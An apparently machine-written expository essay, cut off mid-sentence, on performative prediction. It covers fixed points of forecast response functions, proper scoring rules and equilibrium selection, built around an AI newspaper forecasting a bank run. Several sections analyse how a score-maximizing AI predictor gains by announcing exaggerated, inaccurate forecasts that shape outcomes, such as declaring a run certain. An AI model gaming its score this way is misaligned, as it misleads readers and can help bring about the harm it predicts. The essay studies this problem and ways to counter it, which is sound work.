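# Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts: which equilibrium selection criteria apply to a lone predictor

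## Several forecasts that would each come true

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that comes true at least partly because someone announced it. When a newspaper reports that a bank is in danger, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank will fail if it loses enough deposits at once. A forecast can also be self-defeating. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a side road, drivers may switch to that road and fill it. Economists have written about such effects since the 1920s and sociologists since the 1940s. Machine learning researchers took up the subject in 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out the act it names.

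For a long time, it was unclear whether anyone could publish an accurate forecast of an event that reacts to forecasts. This turned out to be possible under fairly mild conditions, but often several forecasts, some of them far apart, would each prove accurate once announced. A forecaster who wants only to be right then has no obvious reason to announce one rather than another, although the choice may decide whether a bank survives. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, have long faced a similar problem and have developed criteria for dealing with it. Most of those criteria assume several players, each with something to gain or lose, and a lone forecaster does not fit that assumption.

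### The response function

A forecaster announces a probability p that an event will happen. The response function f gives the probability f(p) that the event happens once people have heard the forecast and acted on it. For tomorrow's rain, f is flat because the forecast does not affect the weather, but for a bank run, f varies strongly with p because depositors act on what they hear.

An announced forecast p is accurate when the event then has probability p, that is, when f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of f, which here we can also call a self-consistent forecast.

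Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that will serve throughout. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run responds to the forecast as follows:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

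Substituting p = 0.6 makes the middle bracket zero, so the whole product vanishes and f(0.6) = 0.6. If the paper announces a 60% chance of a run, the chance of a run is 60%. The same thing happens at 0.1 and at 0.9, and nowhere else, because a product is zero only when one of its factors is. Some other values show what goes wrong between these points:

| Announced probability p | Resulting probability f(p) |
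|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

A paper that announces 30% reassures enough depositors to bring the real figure down to about 25%, and one that announces 80% frightens enough of them to push it up to about 82%. Both forecasts are wrong because announcing them changes what depositors do. The three fixed points are forecasts that would come true if announced, but they describe very different weeks for the bank.

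The function is invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real bank. Oesterheld and colleagues call it monotonic, which is almost right. It falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point until p reaches about 0.007, then rises. This small dip does not affect the argument.

The steepness of the curve in the middle does matter. If changing the forecast always moved the probability by at most a fixed fraction (less than one) of that change, there could be only one fixed point. This follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Oesterheld and colleagues cite for this purpose. Several fixed points therefore require a stretch where the public overreacts. In the bank-run function, that stretch runs from p = 0.3 to about p = 0.77, where raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by more than one point.

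Such overreaction has a simple behavioural explanation. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, while depositors are trackers because each one's money is at greater risk as more of the others withdraw. In the paper's model, expectations are self-fulfilling when all or most people are trackers. A fully believed public forecast can then be correct even where no correct private forecast was available, because the announcement gives people something to converge on.

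### The existence results of 1954

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, was the first prominent writer on the problem, and he thought it had no solution. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that invalidated it. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which treated forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon replied the same year with a paper on election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog.

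Both papers rest on a distinction between a private prediction, which the forecaster shares with no one and which changes nothing, and a public one, which people hear and act on. They ask whether a public prediction can change events and still come true.

For a single probability, the argument uses the gap f(p) − p between the resulting probability and the one the forecaster announced. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no probability lies below 0. At p = 1 it cannot be positive, because none lies above 1. If f is continuous (has no jumps), the gap must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast is accurate there. In the bank-run case the gap is 0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell Simon's version with a pencil and a square: any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving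 the square, must touch the diagonal. For forecasts over many outcomes at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map of a suitable region into itself.

Continuity is a substantive assumption, and other writers have found further limits. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) showed that when public predictions draw on more than a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. Palacio-Vera notes that finding the fixed point in Grunberg and Modigliani's model requires knowing every equation of the market, including the one for how far suppliers will believe the forecast, so a correct prediction may exist that no forecaster ever discovers.

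The theorem's chief weakness for the present question is that it guarantees at least one crossing but puts no upper limit on the number. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it may cross once, three times as the bank-run curve does, or more. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) says the drawback of Brouwer's theorem is that its weak conditions establish only existence, without uniqueness or stability. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, writes that the trouble with self-consistent forecasts is "not existence but multiplicity". His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 makes that number come true, and 0.8 also works, though only precariously. Heitzig argues that a forecaster who picks any of these numbers makes a decision about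 the founder's future on grounds that her question did not supply.

A forecast can be accurate and still be poor in other respects. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make accurate predictions however the public responds, a question the 1954 papers had left open. He also constructed cases in which such predictions match the outcome probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose that f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(1) = 1. A forecast of 0.5 is then perfectly accurate but leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would be just as accurate and leave no doubt about the outcome.

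### Scores, and what they reward

The usual incentive for a forecaster to be accurate is a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a score from the forecast and the actual outcome, which the forecaster tries to maximize. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, whenever the forecast does not affect the outcome, announcing the true probability gives a higher expected score than announcing anything else.

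Two such rules will be enough. Write p_i for the probability that the forecast gave to outcome i. The quadratic score is

S(p, i) = 2p_i − (the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities)

and the logarithmic score is simply S(p, i) = log p_i. The second is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. It punishes overconfidence without limit, since the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

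Suppose that the true chance of a run is 0.3 and that the forecast cannot change it. If a forecaster announces 0.3 for a run, and so 0.7 for no run, the squares of the two probabilities sum to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. The quadratic score is then 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if the run happens and 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.58. Announcing 0.5 would score 0.5 in either case. With two outcomes, announcing p when the true chance is q lowers the expected score by 2(p − q)², so announcing q gives the highest expected score.

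When a forecast affects the outcome, "the best forecast" can mean two things. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them. A performatively stable forecast scores best against the outcome distribution it produces, with that distribution held fixed. A performatively optimal forecast has the highest expected score when each forecast is scored against the distribution it would itself produce.

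Oesterheld and colleagues note that under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. If the event's probability is held at f(p), reporting f(p) gives the highest expected score, so p can be best only if p = f(p). But when the forecast's effect on the event is counted, the optimal forecast need not be a fixed point. In the bank-run case with the quadratic score, the optimal forecast is p = 1. It produces a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.892, while the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, which each match the probability they produce, score 0.82. Forecasting a certain run is slightly inaccurate, but it scores higher because it makes the outcome more predictable.

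The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even when only one forecast is stable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads has probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecaster announces 0.5 + θ, and a second, mirror-image coin behaves the same way towards tails. The stable forecast is θ = 0.25, where the announced 75% matches the actual probability. Expected squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the forecaster announces about 83% for an event whose probability is then about 77%.

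Fixed points are still desirable because, without some guarantee that p lies close to f(p), a reader who sees "60%" can conclude nothing about the actual danger. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt the fixed point as their standard of honesty for this reason. But 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all meet this standard, and a forecaster cannot choose among them from experience. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a forecaster collects at such a point never count against it. A newspaper that announced 0.9 in a hundred similar weeks and saw about ninety runs would have an excellent record, but that record would not show that a forecast of 0.1 would have prevented about eighty of those runs.

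### Two hunters with the same difficulty

Game theorists usually illustrate this situation with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3, whatever the other does. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first hunter's payoff.

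| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, because a hunter who switched would fall from 4 to 3, and also for both to hunt hare, because a hunter who switched would fall from 3 to 0. It is not an equilibrium for one to hunt stag and the other hare, because the one hunting stag alone would do better with a hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4. Hunting stag then yields 3/4 × 4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare, so neither hunter can gain by changing.

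The stag hunt closely resembles the bank example. Palacio-Vera likens the behaviour of his trackers, who include depositors, to that of players in the assurance game, another name for the stag hunt. Each person wants to do what the others are doing. A fixed point also passes the same kind of test as a Nash equilibrium. Given the probability of a run that the announcement produced, the forecaster could not have scored better with a different number, just as a hunter in equilibrium could not have eaten better given what the other hunter did.

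The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the hunters should play, just as f(p) = p doesn't determine which forecast the newspaper should print. But the hunters can also use their payoffs to rank the equilibria, in more than one way. Both prefer hunting the stag together, which gives each of them 4 instead of 3. But each would lose 3 by hunting the stag alone and only 1 by hunting a hare while the other waits for the stag, so hunting hares is less risky.

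The newspaper's AI has no such payoffs. The depositors have plenty at stake, but f describes only what they do, and many different sets of gains and losses could produce the same curve. The AI has only its score. Among accurate forecasts, the quadratic score is better on average for those farther from even odds, regardless of what happens to anyone's savings. It is still unclear which of the criteria that game theorists devised for the hunters apply when the only payoff is a score, and how to choose among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 when they do not.

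## Payoff dominance and the score of an accurate forecast

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together payoff-dominates both other equilibria, because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 3. The criterion doesn't rank equilibria when the players' interests conflict. If one equilibrium gave the two hunters 5 and 2 and another gave them 2 and 5, neither would payoff-dominate the other.

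Harsanyi and Selten circulated a version of their solution as a working paper, *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 5* (1984), and published the complete theory as a book in 1988. In the book, they recommended the payoff-dominant equilibrium for the stag hunt, even though hunting hares is safer. Harsanyi later changed his mind, and in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) he proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimating from this how probable each equilibrium is, and selecting the most probable one. For the stag hunt, he now relied on risk dominance, which compares what the players lose by deviating alone.

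Robert Aumann, another game theorist, had raised a different difficulty in 1990, which is that talking beforehand may not help two hunters reach the better equilibrium. Suppose a hunter who goes after hares catches slightly more when the other hunts the stag, say 3.5 instead of 3. Both equilibria survive this change, but a hunter who has already decided on hares now gains 0.5 by persuading the other to hunt the stag, and will therefore promise to hunt it too. A sincere hunter would make the same promise, so the promise is no evidence of what the hunter will do. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, an experimental test of this argument, quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic in 1996 but suspected that talk would help anyway.

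Experiments partly support both sides. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, play without communication converged to the worse equilibrium, and communication moved it towards the better one. But the effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile in games where each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice, as Aumann had argued. Charness (2000) notes that failures to coordinate are a particular danger when the efficient equilibrium is not the risk-dominant one. Even when the two criteria agree, people do not always follow them. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half the subjects chose the strategy belonging to the equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

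One could apply payoff dominance to the depositors. In the stag hunt, which Carlsson and van Damme (1991) define for any number of players in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, each player chooses between a safe strategy with a certain payoff and a risky one whose payoff rises with the number of others who choose it. Leaving money in a shaky bank is roughly the risky strategy. If all depositors do better when all of them stay, payoff dominance favours a quiet week, which corresponds to the forecast of 0.1 among the three fixed points. But this ranking uses the depositors' gains and losses, which are not part of the forecaster's score.

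### Regret is zero at every fixed point

A lone forecaster has no partner to persuade or mistrust, so Aumann's objection does not apply. With a single player, payoff dominance means choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoff. Payoffs would not distinguish between accurate forecasts if a proper score rated them all equally, as one might expect of a score designed to reward accuracy.

The expectation is correct if the payoff is regret, the amount by which a forecast falls short of the best forecast of the same outcomes. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q, and G(q) for the honest score S(q, q). A forecast p produces a run with probability f(p), and nobody predicting that same week could expect more than G(f(p)). The regret is therefore

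G(f(p)) − S(p, f(p))

and for the quadratic score this equals 2(p − f(p))². It is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 alike. A forecaster who minimizes regret has a reason to announce a fixed point and no reason to prefer one of them.

Two forecasts with the same regret can have very different expected scores. If a newspaper announces a probability of 0.3 for a run, the run happens with probability 0.246, and if it announces 1, the run happens with probability 0.946. Both forecasts are off by 0.054 and have a regret of about 0.006, but their expected scores are 0.623 and 0.892.

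Oesterheld and colleagues study regret over many rounds, comparing the forecaster with an expert who knows the forecast, and hence the resulting probability, but not the outcome. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average error of the forecasts does. The forecasts need not converge. Average regret would go to zero for a newspaper that announced 0.1 and 0.9 in alternate weeks, just as it would for one that always announced 0.1.

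This equal treatment depends on the choice of expert. An expert who knew each outcome in advance would forecast it with certainty every week and score 1 each time under the quadratic rule. Regret would then be 1 minus the forecaster's own score, so minimizing regret would be the same as maximizing the score. Expected regret per week would be 0.18 at 0.1 and 0.9 but 0.48 at 0.6. Letting the expert's forecasts produce their own outcomes has a similar effect. Jagadeesan and colleagues do this in work from 2022 that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, and in that setting only a forecaster who approaches the performatively optimal forecast can bring average regret to zero.

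Accurate forecasts can tie even when the payoff is expected score. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the names of the outcomes leaves every score unchanged. If f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, then announcing no chance of a run and announcing a certain run are both accurate, and a symmetric rule gives both the highest possible score. In the bank example, f has no such fixed points, because what depositors will do remains uncertain even after the most confident announcement.

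### Why the extreme fixed points score best

At a fixed point the expected score is G(p), so the shape of G determines how a score-maximizing forecaster ranks the fixed points.

Under the quadratic rule, an announcement of 0.6 scores 0.68 if there is a run and 0.28 if there is none. If the true probability of a run is q, the expected score is 0.28 + 0.4q, which is a straight line in q. Every other announcement has its own line. Strict propriety means that at each q the highest line is the one for the announcement q, and its height there is G(q). The graph of G therefore runs along the top of these lines and touches each at a single point, so it bends upwards everywhere, which means that G is strictly convex.

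The line for 0.6 slopes upwards, so to the right of 0.6 it is above 0.52, its value at 0.6, and G is above the line. At q = 0.9, the line has reached 0.64 and G is 0.82. If the line sloped downwards, every fixed point to the left would score more than the one at 0.6. Whichever strictly proper rule the newspaper adopts, any fixed point on at least one side of 0.6 scores higher.

Oesterheld and colleagues state the result for any number of outcomes. If a fixed point is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of those others has a higher expected score. In the bank-run case, 0.6 is 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9. Under any strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, so G(0.6) is below the same weighted average of G(0.1) and G(0.9), and at least one of those two forecasts scores higher than 0.6. With two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest. With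 three, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and only the corners of the smallest convex polygon containing all the fixed points can score best.

Convexity does not decide between 0.1 and 0.9. The quadratic score has G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which comes to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 at 0.1 and to the same sum in reverse order at 0.9. At 0.6 it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The tie is an accident of the example, in which the outer fixed points happen to lie equally far from even odds. If the upper one were at 0.85, it would score only 0.745, and the lower one would win. Asymmetric rules break the tie directly. Any strictly convex function can serve as G for some strictly proper rule, by a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007, so a designer can start from the ranking and work backwards:

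| Honest score G(p) | At 0.1 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic: p² + (1 − p)² | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Logarithmic: p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) | −0.325 | −0.673 | −0.325 |
| p² | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| (1 − p)² | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The rule with G(p) = p² awards 2p − p² if there is a run and −p² if there is none. Doubling these scores, then subtracting 1 if there is a run and adding 1 if there is none, gives exactly the quadratic score, even though the rule appears to favor runs. The added amounts depend only on the outcome. A forecaster of tomorrow's rain can't change them by announcing a different probability, so the rule remains strictly proper.

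For a forecaster who can influence the outcome, the same amounts are a reason to care whether the bank has a run. If the newspaper added just 0.01 to the quadratic score for every week without a run, the expected score would become 0.829 at a forecast of 0.1 and 0.821 at 0.9, breaking the tie. Someone who checked only that the rule was strictly proper would not notice the problem.

Oesterheld and colleagues define the oracle game so that its equilibria are exactly the fixed points. Both players get G(p) at each equilibrium, so adding a second player does not change the ranking.

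### When accuracy does not pay best

So far the forecaster has been choosing only among accurate forecasts, but a forecaster who maximizes expected score and counts its own influence has no reason to limit itself to them. The calculation below puts Oesterheld and colleagues' response function into the quadratic score, and is not one of their results.

A forecast of certainty scores 1 if it comes true and −1 if it does not. The optimal forecast is a certain run, which produces a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. Forecasting with certainty that there will be no run produces a run with probability 0.081, so the expected score is 0.919 − 0.081 = 0.838. Both scores exceed the 0.82 available at the best fixed points. Among low forecasts, about 0.03 is best and does slightly better than zero, producing a run with probability 0.082 and an expected score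 of about 0.844.

To see why exaggeration pays, split the expected quadratic score into two parts:

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − 2(p − f(p))²

G(f(p)) rewards a predictable outcome, and the subtracted term penalizes inaccuracy. If the predictor raises its announcement from the fixed point at 0.9 to 0.91, the chance of a run rises to about 0.906, which adds 0.010 to the first term. The forecast is now wrong by less than half a percentage point, and because the penalty depends on the square of the error, it is only about 0.00003. The predictor therefore scores higher by leaving the fixed point, and in this example its score keeps rising all the way to p = 1.

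The two outer fixed points have equal scores, but the forecasts just beyond them do not. A forecaster free to exaggerate would announce that a run is certain, which would make the chance of a run 95%, even though a forecast of 3% would have kept it near 8%. The logarithmic score rules out announcing 100%, but the best forecast under it is still about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

The coin whose bias depends on the forecast had only one fixed point, and there too an exaggerated forecast had a higher expected score than the accurate one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no choice of strictly proper rule prevents this. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that has no other fixed point but gives some inaccurate forecast a higher expected score. They start from f(p) = p, where the event's probability always equals the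 forecast. Every forecast is then accurate, and because the expected score of an accurate forecast is strictly convex in p, some other forecast scores more than the chosen one. They then shift the response slightly towards the chosen point. This makes the other forecast inaccurate, but a small enough shift lowers its expected score by less than its advantage.

With the quadratic score, the pull does not have to be especially small. Suppose f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, whose only fixed point is 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.52. Announcing 1 raises the event's probability to 0.96 and gives an expected score of 0.92.

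Such cases are not rare among the possible response functions. At a fixed point, the expected score changes with the forecast at a rate equal to the slope of f times the slope of G, so the fixed point can be optimal only if one of those slopes is zero. The slope of f is zero when a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event. The slope of G is zero only at its minimum, which for a symmetric rule is at even odds. At 0.9 in the bank-run case, f has slope 0.64 and G has slope 1.6, so that fixed point is not optimal.

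Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a smooth response function drawn at random has, with probability one, no optimal fixed point in the interior, where every outcome has positive probability. This holds if the distribution does not concentrate on particular values and slopes. The result does not cover forecasts that give one outcome probability one, and such a forecast can be both accurate and optimal if it makes itself true.

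The evidence on how large the errors are comes from simulations. For two outcomes and a straight-line response, the forecast's maximum error under the quadratic score is half the slope of the line, as long as the slope is no more than 0.5. Suppose that the only fixed point is 5/6 and that each additional percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the event's probability. The forecast with the best expected score is then 100%, but the event happens with probability 87.5%, so even this fairly weak influence leads to an error of 12.5 percentage points.

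Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the case of five outcomes, again with the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and analysed the 948 runs that finished within two minutes. The optimal forecast was on average 0.100 away from the distribution it produced, with a standard deviation of 0.077. This distance is the square root of the summed squared errors, so 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs.

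The errors correlated more strongly with how far the fixed point lay from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with how strongly the forecast influenced events (0.31). That fits the bank-run arithmetic, where the gain from exaggerating grows as the forecast moves away from even odds. But linear functions like these have only one fixed point, apart from degenerate cases, so the simulation cannot show which of several fixed points a forecaster would end up near. It also does not measure how strongly any real public reacts to forecasts.

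### Scoring rules made to measure

If exaggeration pays because the reward for predictability outweighs the penalty for inaccuracy, a designer could try to increase the penalty. Write g for the slope of G and g′ for the rate at which that slope changes. At an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the error satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

where f′ is the slope of the response function. The designer cannot change f′, but can choose a G for which g/g′ is small. The ratio never exceeds 0.5 for the quadratic score and about 0.22 for the logarithmic score, so switching from the one to the other roughly halves the guaranteed maximum error.

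For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a designer who knows an upper bound on the slope of f can make the error as small as desired by using an exponential rule. Its simplest form is G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, where the designer picks K. The slope of G is e^(Kp) and changes at the rate Ke^(Kp), so the ratio of the slope to its rate of change is 1/K at every forecast. If the slope of f never exceeds L, the error never exceeds L/K.

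In the bank-run case the steepest slope is about 1.25, so K = 125 keeps the error within one percentage point. The best announcement is then about 0.913, which is close to honest, since the resulting chance of a run is about 0.908. But this G rises steadily with p, so the highest of the three fixed points always scores best, and the newspaper's rule in effect selects the forecast that a run is likely. Reversing the rule, with 1 − p in place of p, would give an equally honest forecast just below 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster still has a strong incentive besides honesty, though one compatible with it.

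The exponential rule also has a practical defect. With K = 125, a small misreport near 0.9 lowers the forecaster's expected score by about 10^43 times as much as an equal misreport near 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues compare such a rule to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another, and they warn that an AI model trained on it may predict badly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule with the same guarantee must have stakes that vary across the range by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

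With three outcomes, the guarantee is unavailable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule, some response function within the given limit on sensitivity makes an error of at least a certain size optimal. The triangle of possible forecasts can be treated as a map with G as the height of the ground, so that all honest forecasts on a contour line score the same. In their construction, when the forecast moves along a contour, the public responds in a way that shifts the actual probabilities uphill. An honest forecaster stays near the bottom of that shift. One who misreports by moving along the contour loses little, because the score barely changes in that direction, and gains from the uphill shift. With only two outcomes, the map is a line with no sideways direction, which is why a tailored rule can work there.

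That minimum is low. In their proof, it is about 0.013 times the limit on the public's sensitivity when that limit is small, and they do not claim this is the best possible figure. So the theorem does not rule out forecasts accurate enough for practical use, but it does mean that nobody can reduce the error to zero by redesigning the score while the forecaster still gains from its own influence. Training that does not reward this influence avoids the problem, and expected score then no longer ranks the fixed points.

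A forecaster who does maximize expected score can apply payoff dominance, but the ranking means something different than it does for the hunters. The hunters' 4 stands for meat they will eat. Under a symmetric rule, the forecaster's 0.82 measures only how predictable the week was, and a bank that almost certainly fails is as predictable as one that almost certainly survives. Under an asymmetric rule, the score also reflects which of those outcomes the rule's designer made more rewarding, knowingly or not.

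## Risk dominance and the cost of being wrong alone

Harsanyi and Selten formalized the greater safety of hunting hares as a criterion called risk dominance. For each of two equilibria, they multiply the amounts that the two players would each lose by switching alone to their strategy from the other equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

In the stag hunt, a hunter loses 1 by switching alone to hares when both hunt the stag, and 3 by switching alone to the stag when both hunt hares. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1 for hunting the stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hunting hares, so hunting hares is risk-dominant.

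A hunter who chooses the stag when the other has chosen hares loses 3. This large loss counts in favour of the hare equilibrium because it is a reason to choose hares when in doubt.

The product matters when the players have different stakes. Suppose a hare is still worth 3 to one hunter, Ann, but only 1 to the other, Bob. Ann loses 1 by leaving the stag and Bob loses 3, while Ann loses 3 by leaving the hares and Bob loses 1. Both products are 3, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

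### How sure a hunter has to be

The same comparison can start from beliefs. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability x, hunting the stag is worth 4x on average and hunting hares is worth 3. Hunting the stag is therefore better only if x is above 3/4, so hunting hares is better whenever the probability that the other hunts hares is above 1/4.

A player's threshold for one equilibrium is the loss from leaving the other equilibrium divided by the sum of the two losses, which gives 3/(3 + 1) for the stag and 1/(3 + 1) for hares. With two players and two strategies each, an equilibrium risk-dominates the other exactly when the players' thresholds for it add up to less than 1. The thresholds for hares add up to 1/2, so hares risk-dominate the stag. Ann needs to be 3/4 sure of Bob before she hunts the stag, and Bob needs to be only 1/4 sure of Ann, so their thresholds add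 up to 1 and the result is again a tie.

Multiplying all of Ann's payoffs by a thousand would multiply both products by a thousand and leave her threshold at 3/4. Risk dominance therefore depends on how much doubt each player can tolerate before switching, not on how much anyone has to gain overall.

Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, used such thresholds to define a more general criterion, which also covers games with more than two actions. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, extended the definition to any number of players, each with their own threshold. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others all playing their equilibrium actions, however the remaining probability is spread. Since p already stands for a forecast,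 we write t for this threshold.

Every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes passes the test at t = 1, when each player is certain what the others will do. An equilibrium in dominant strategies, where each player's action is best whatever the others do, passes at t = 0. The smallest t at which an equilibrium passes is the informative number. Suppose two players each get 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, 1 if both choose C, and nothing if their choices differ. The smallest t is 3/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 4/5 for C, by a formula that Kajii and Morris give for such games.

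Kajii and Morris also describe a game with only one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. That equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1, while other combinations of actions give one player 12. Even though it is the only such equilibrium, a player needs to be at least 12/13 sure that the other will play it before playing it too.

Their generalization of risk dominance still requires the players' thresholds to add up to less than 1, and they point out that this gets harder to satisfy as the number of players grows. In the game with A, B and C, the thresholds for A add up to 6/7 with two players but to 9/7 with three. If a bank had a thousand depositors, their thresholds would have to average less than one in a thousand.

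### One forecaster, one loss

The newspaper's AI is a single player, so there is no second player's loss to multiply by its own. One could try to compare the AI's losses alone, but the comparison would depend on how the chance of a run changes with the forecast.

Suppose first that the chance of a run responds to the new forecast. Under the quadratic score, a newspaper that moves from 0.9 to 0.1 still expects 0.82, a change of zero, and one that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 gains 0.30. These changes are differences between expected scores, so comparing them gives the same ranking as comparing payoffs.

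Risk dominance instead holds everything else fixed while one player deviates. This can happen in a stag hunt, where one hunter may set out for the stag and find that the other has gone after hares. For the newspaper, it would mean announcing 0.1 in a week when the chance of a run remained 0.9, which would lower its expected score by 1.28. But this can't happen if readers respond as f describes, because announcing a fixed point, such as 0.1, makes the chance of a run equal to it.

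### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues' oracle game supplies the missing partner. One player, whom we can call the announcer, chooses a forecast p. The other, the modeller, chooses q, an estimate of the chance of a run. They choose simultaneously and receive

announcer: S(p, q)

modeller: S(q, f(p))

where S(p, q) is again the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q. The announcer does best by matching the modeller's estimate, and the modeller does best by matching the chance of a run that the announcement produces.

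Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the announcer's only best response to q is p = q, and the modeller's only best response to p is q = f(p). In an equilibrium both conditions hold, so p = q = f(p) and p is a fixed point. Conversely, if f(p) = p and the modeller chooses q = p, each player's choice is a best response to the other's. The bank-run case therefore has three equilibria, in which both players choose 0.1, both choose 0.6 or both choose 0.9.

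In an earlier account of the game, Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the two players could be parts of a single AI system, one that makes predictions and one that updates the system's beliefs. The game could also arise in an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. If the agent believes that the chance of a run is correlated with its announcement but not caused by it, the equilibria are the only decisions it would still approve of once it was certain of making them.

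The announcer and the modeller have to choose simultaneously. If the announcer moved first, the modeller would answer with q = f(p), and an announcer who foresaw this would choose p to maximize S(p, f(p)). That p is the performatively optimal forecast, which need not be accurate. A newspaper that publishes before its readers act seems closer to the version where the announcer moves first.

### Which forecast is risk-dominant?

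The comparison below is a new calculation from these definitions, not one of Oesterheld and colleagues' results. It takes two fixed points at a time and treats them as the only options open to the announcer and the modeller. With the quadratic score, the game between 0.1 and 0.6 has these payoffs, the announcer's first:

| | Modeller chooses 0.1 | Modeller chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcer chooses 0.1** | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.02, 0.32 |
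| **Announcer chooses 0.6** | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.52 |

A player who deviates alone from 0.1 to 0.6 sees their score fall from 0.82 to 0.32, and one who deviates alone from 0.6 to 0.1 sees it fall from 0.52 to 0.02. Each loss is 0.5, so the product of the two players' losses is 0.25 at both forecasts. The forecasts therefore tie on risk dominance, even though 0.1 payoff-dominates 0.6 by a wide margin. The other pairs also tie, because under the quadratic score the loss from announcing b when the truth is a is 2(a − b)², and swapping a and b doesn't change it.

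Under the logarithmic score, the loss from announcing b when the truth is a is the relative entropy

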